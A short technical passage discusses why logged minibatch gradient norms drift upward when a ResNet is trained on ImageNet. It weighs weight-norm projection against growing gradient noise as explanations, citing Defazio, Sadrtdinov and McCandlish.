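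Defazio asks whether a stronger correction, such as projecting the weights back to a fixed norm after each step, is needed to remove the remaining drift. If ‖ĝ‖ is growing, projection would make the gradient norm rise more, because the gradient norm is proportional to ‖ĝ‖ when the weight norm is fixed. The same layer would then show a 44 per cent rise instead of 20 per cent. Such a run would still be informative, because changes in weight norm could no longer affect the curve. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fixed the weight norm in this way for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but not for a ResNet on ImageNet with a falling learning rate.

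Defazio plotted minibatch gradients, so the slow rise could be in the full-batch gradient or in the noise. If the noise scale is near the ImageNet average that McCandlish and colleagues measured in 2018, noise makes up almost all of the logged norm at this batch size. A 20 per cent rise in the norm would then require the gradient variance to grow by about 44 per cent, or the squared full-batch gradient norm to grow more than fiftyfold. Growing noise is the more likely explanation, and measuring the full-batch gradient at a few checkpoints of an SGDC run would test it.
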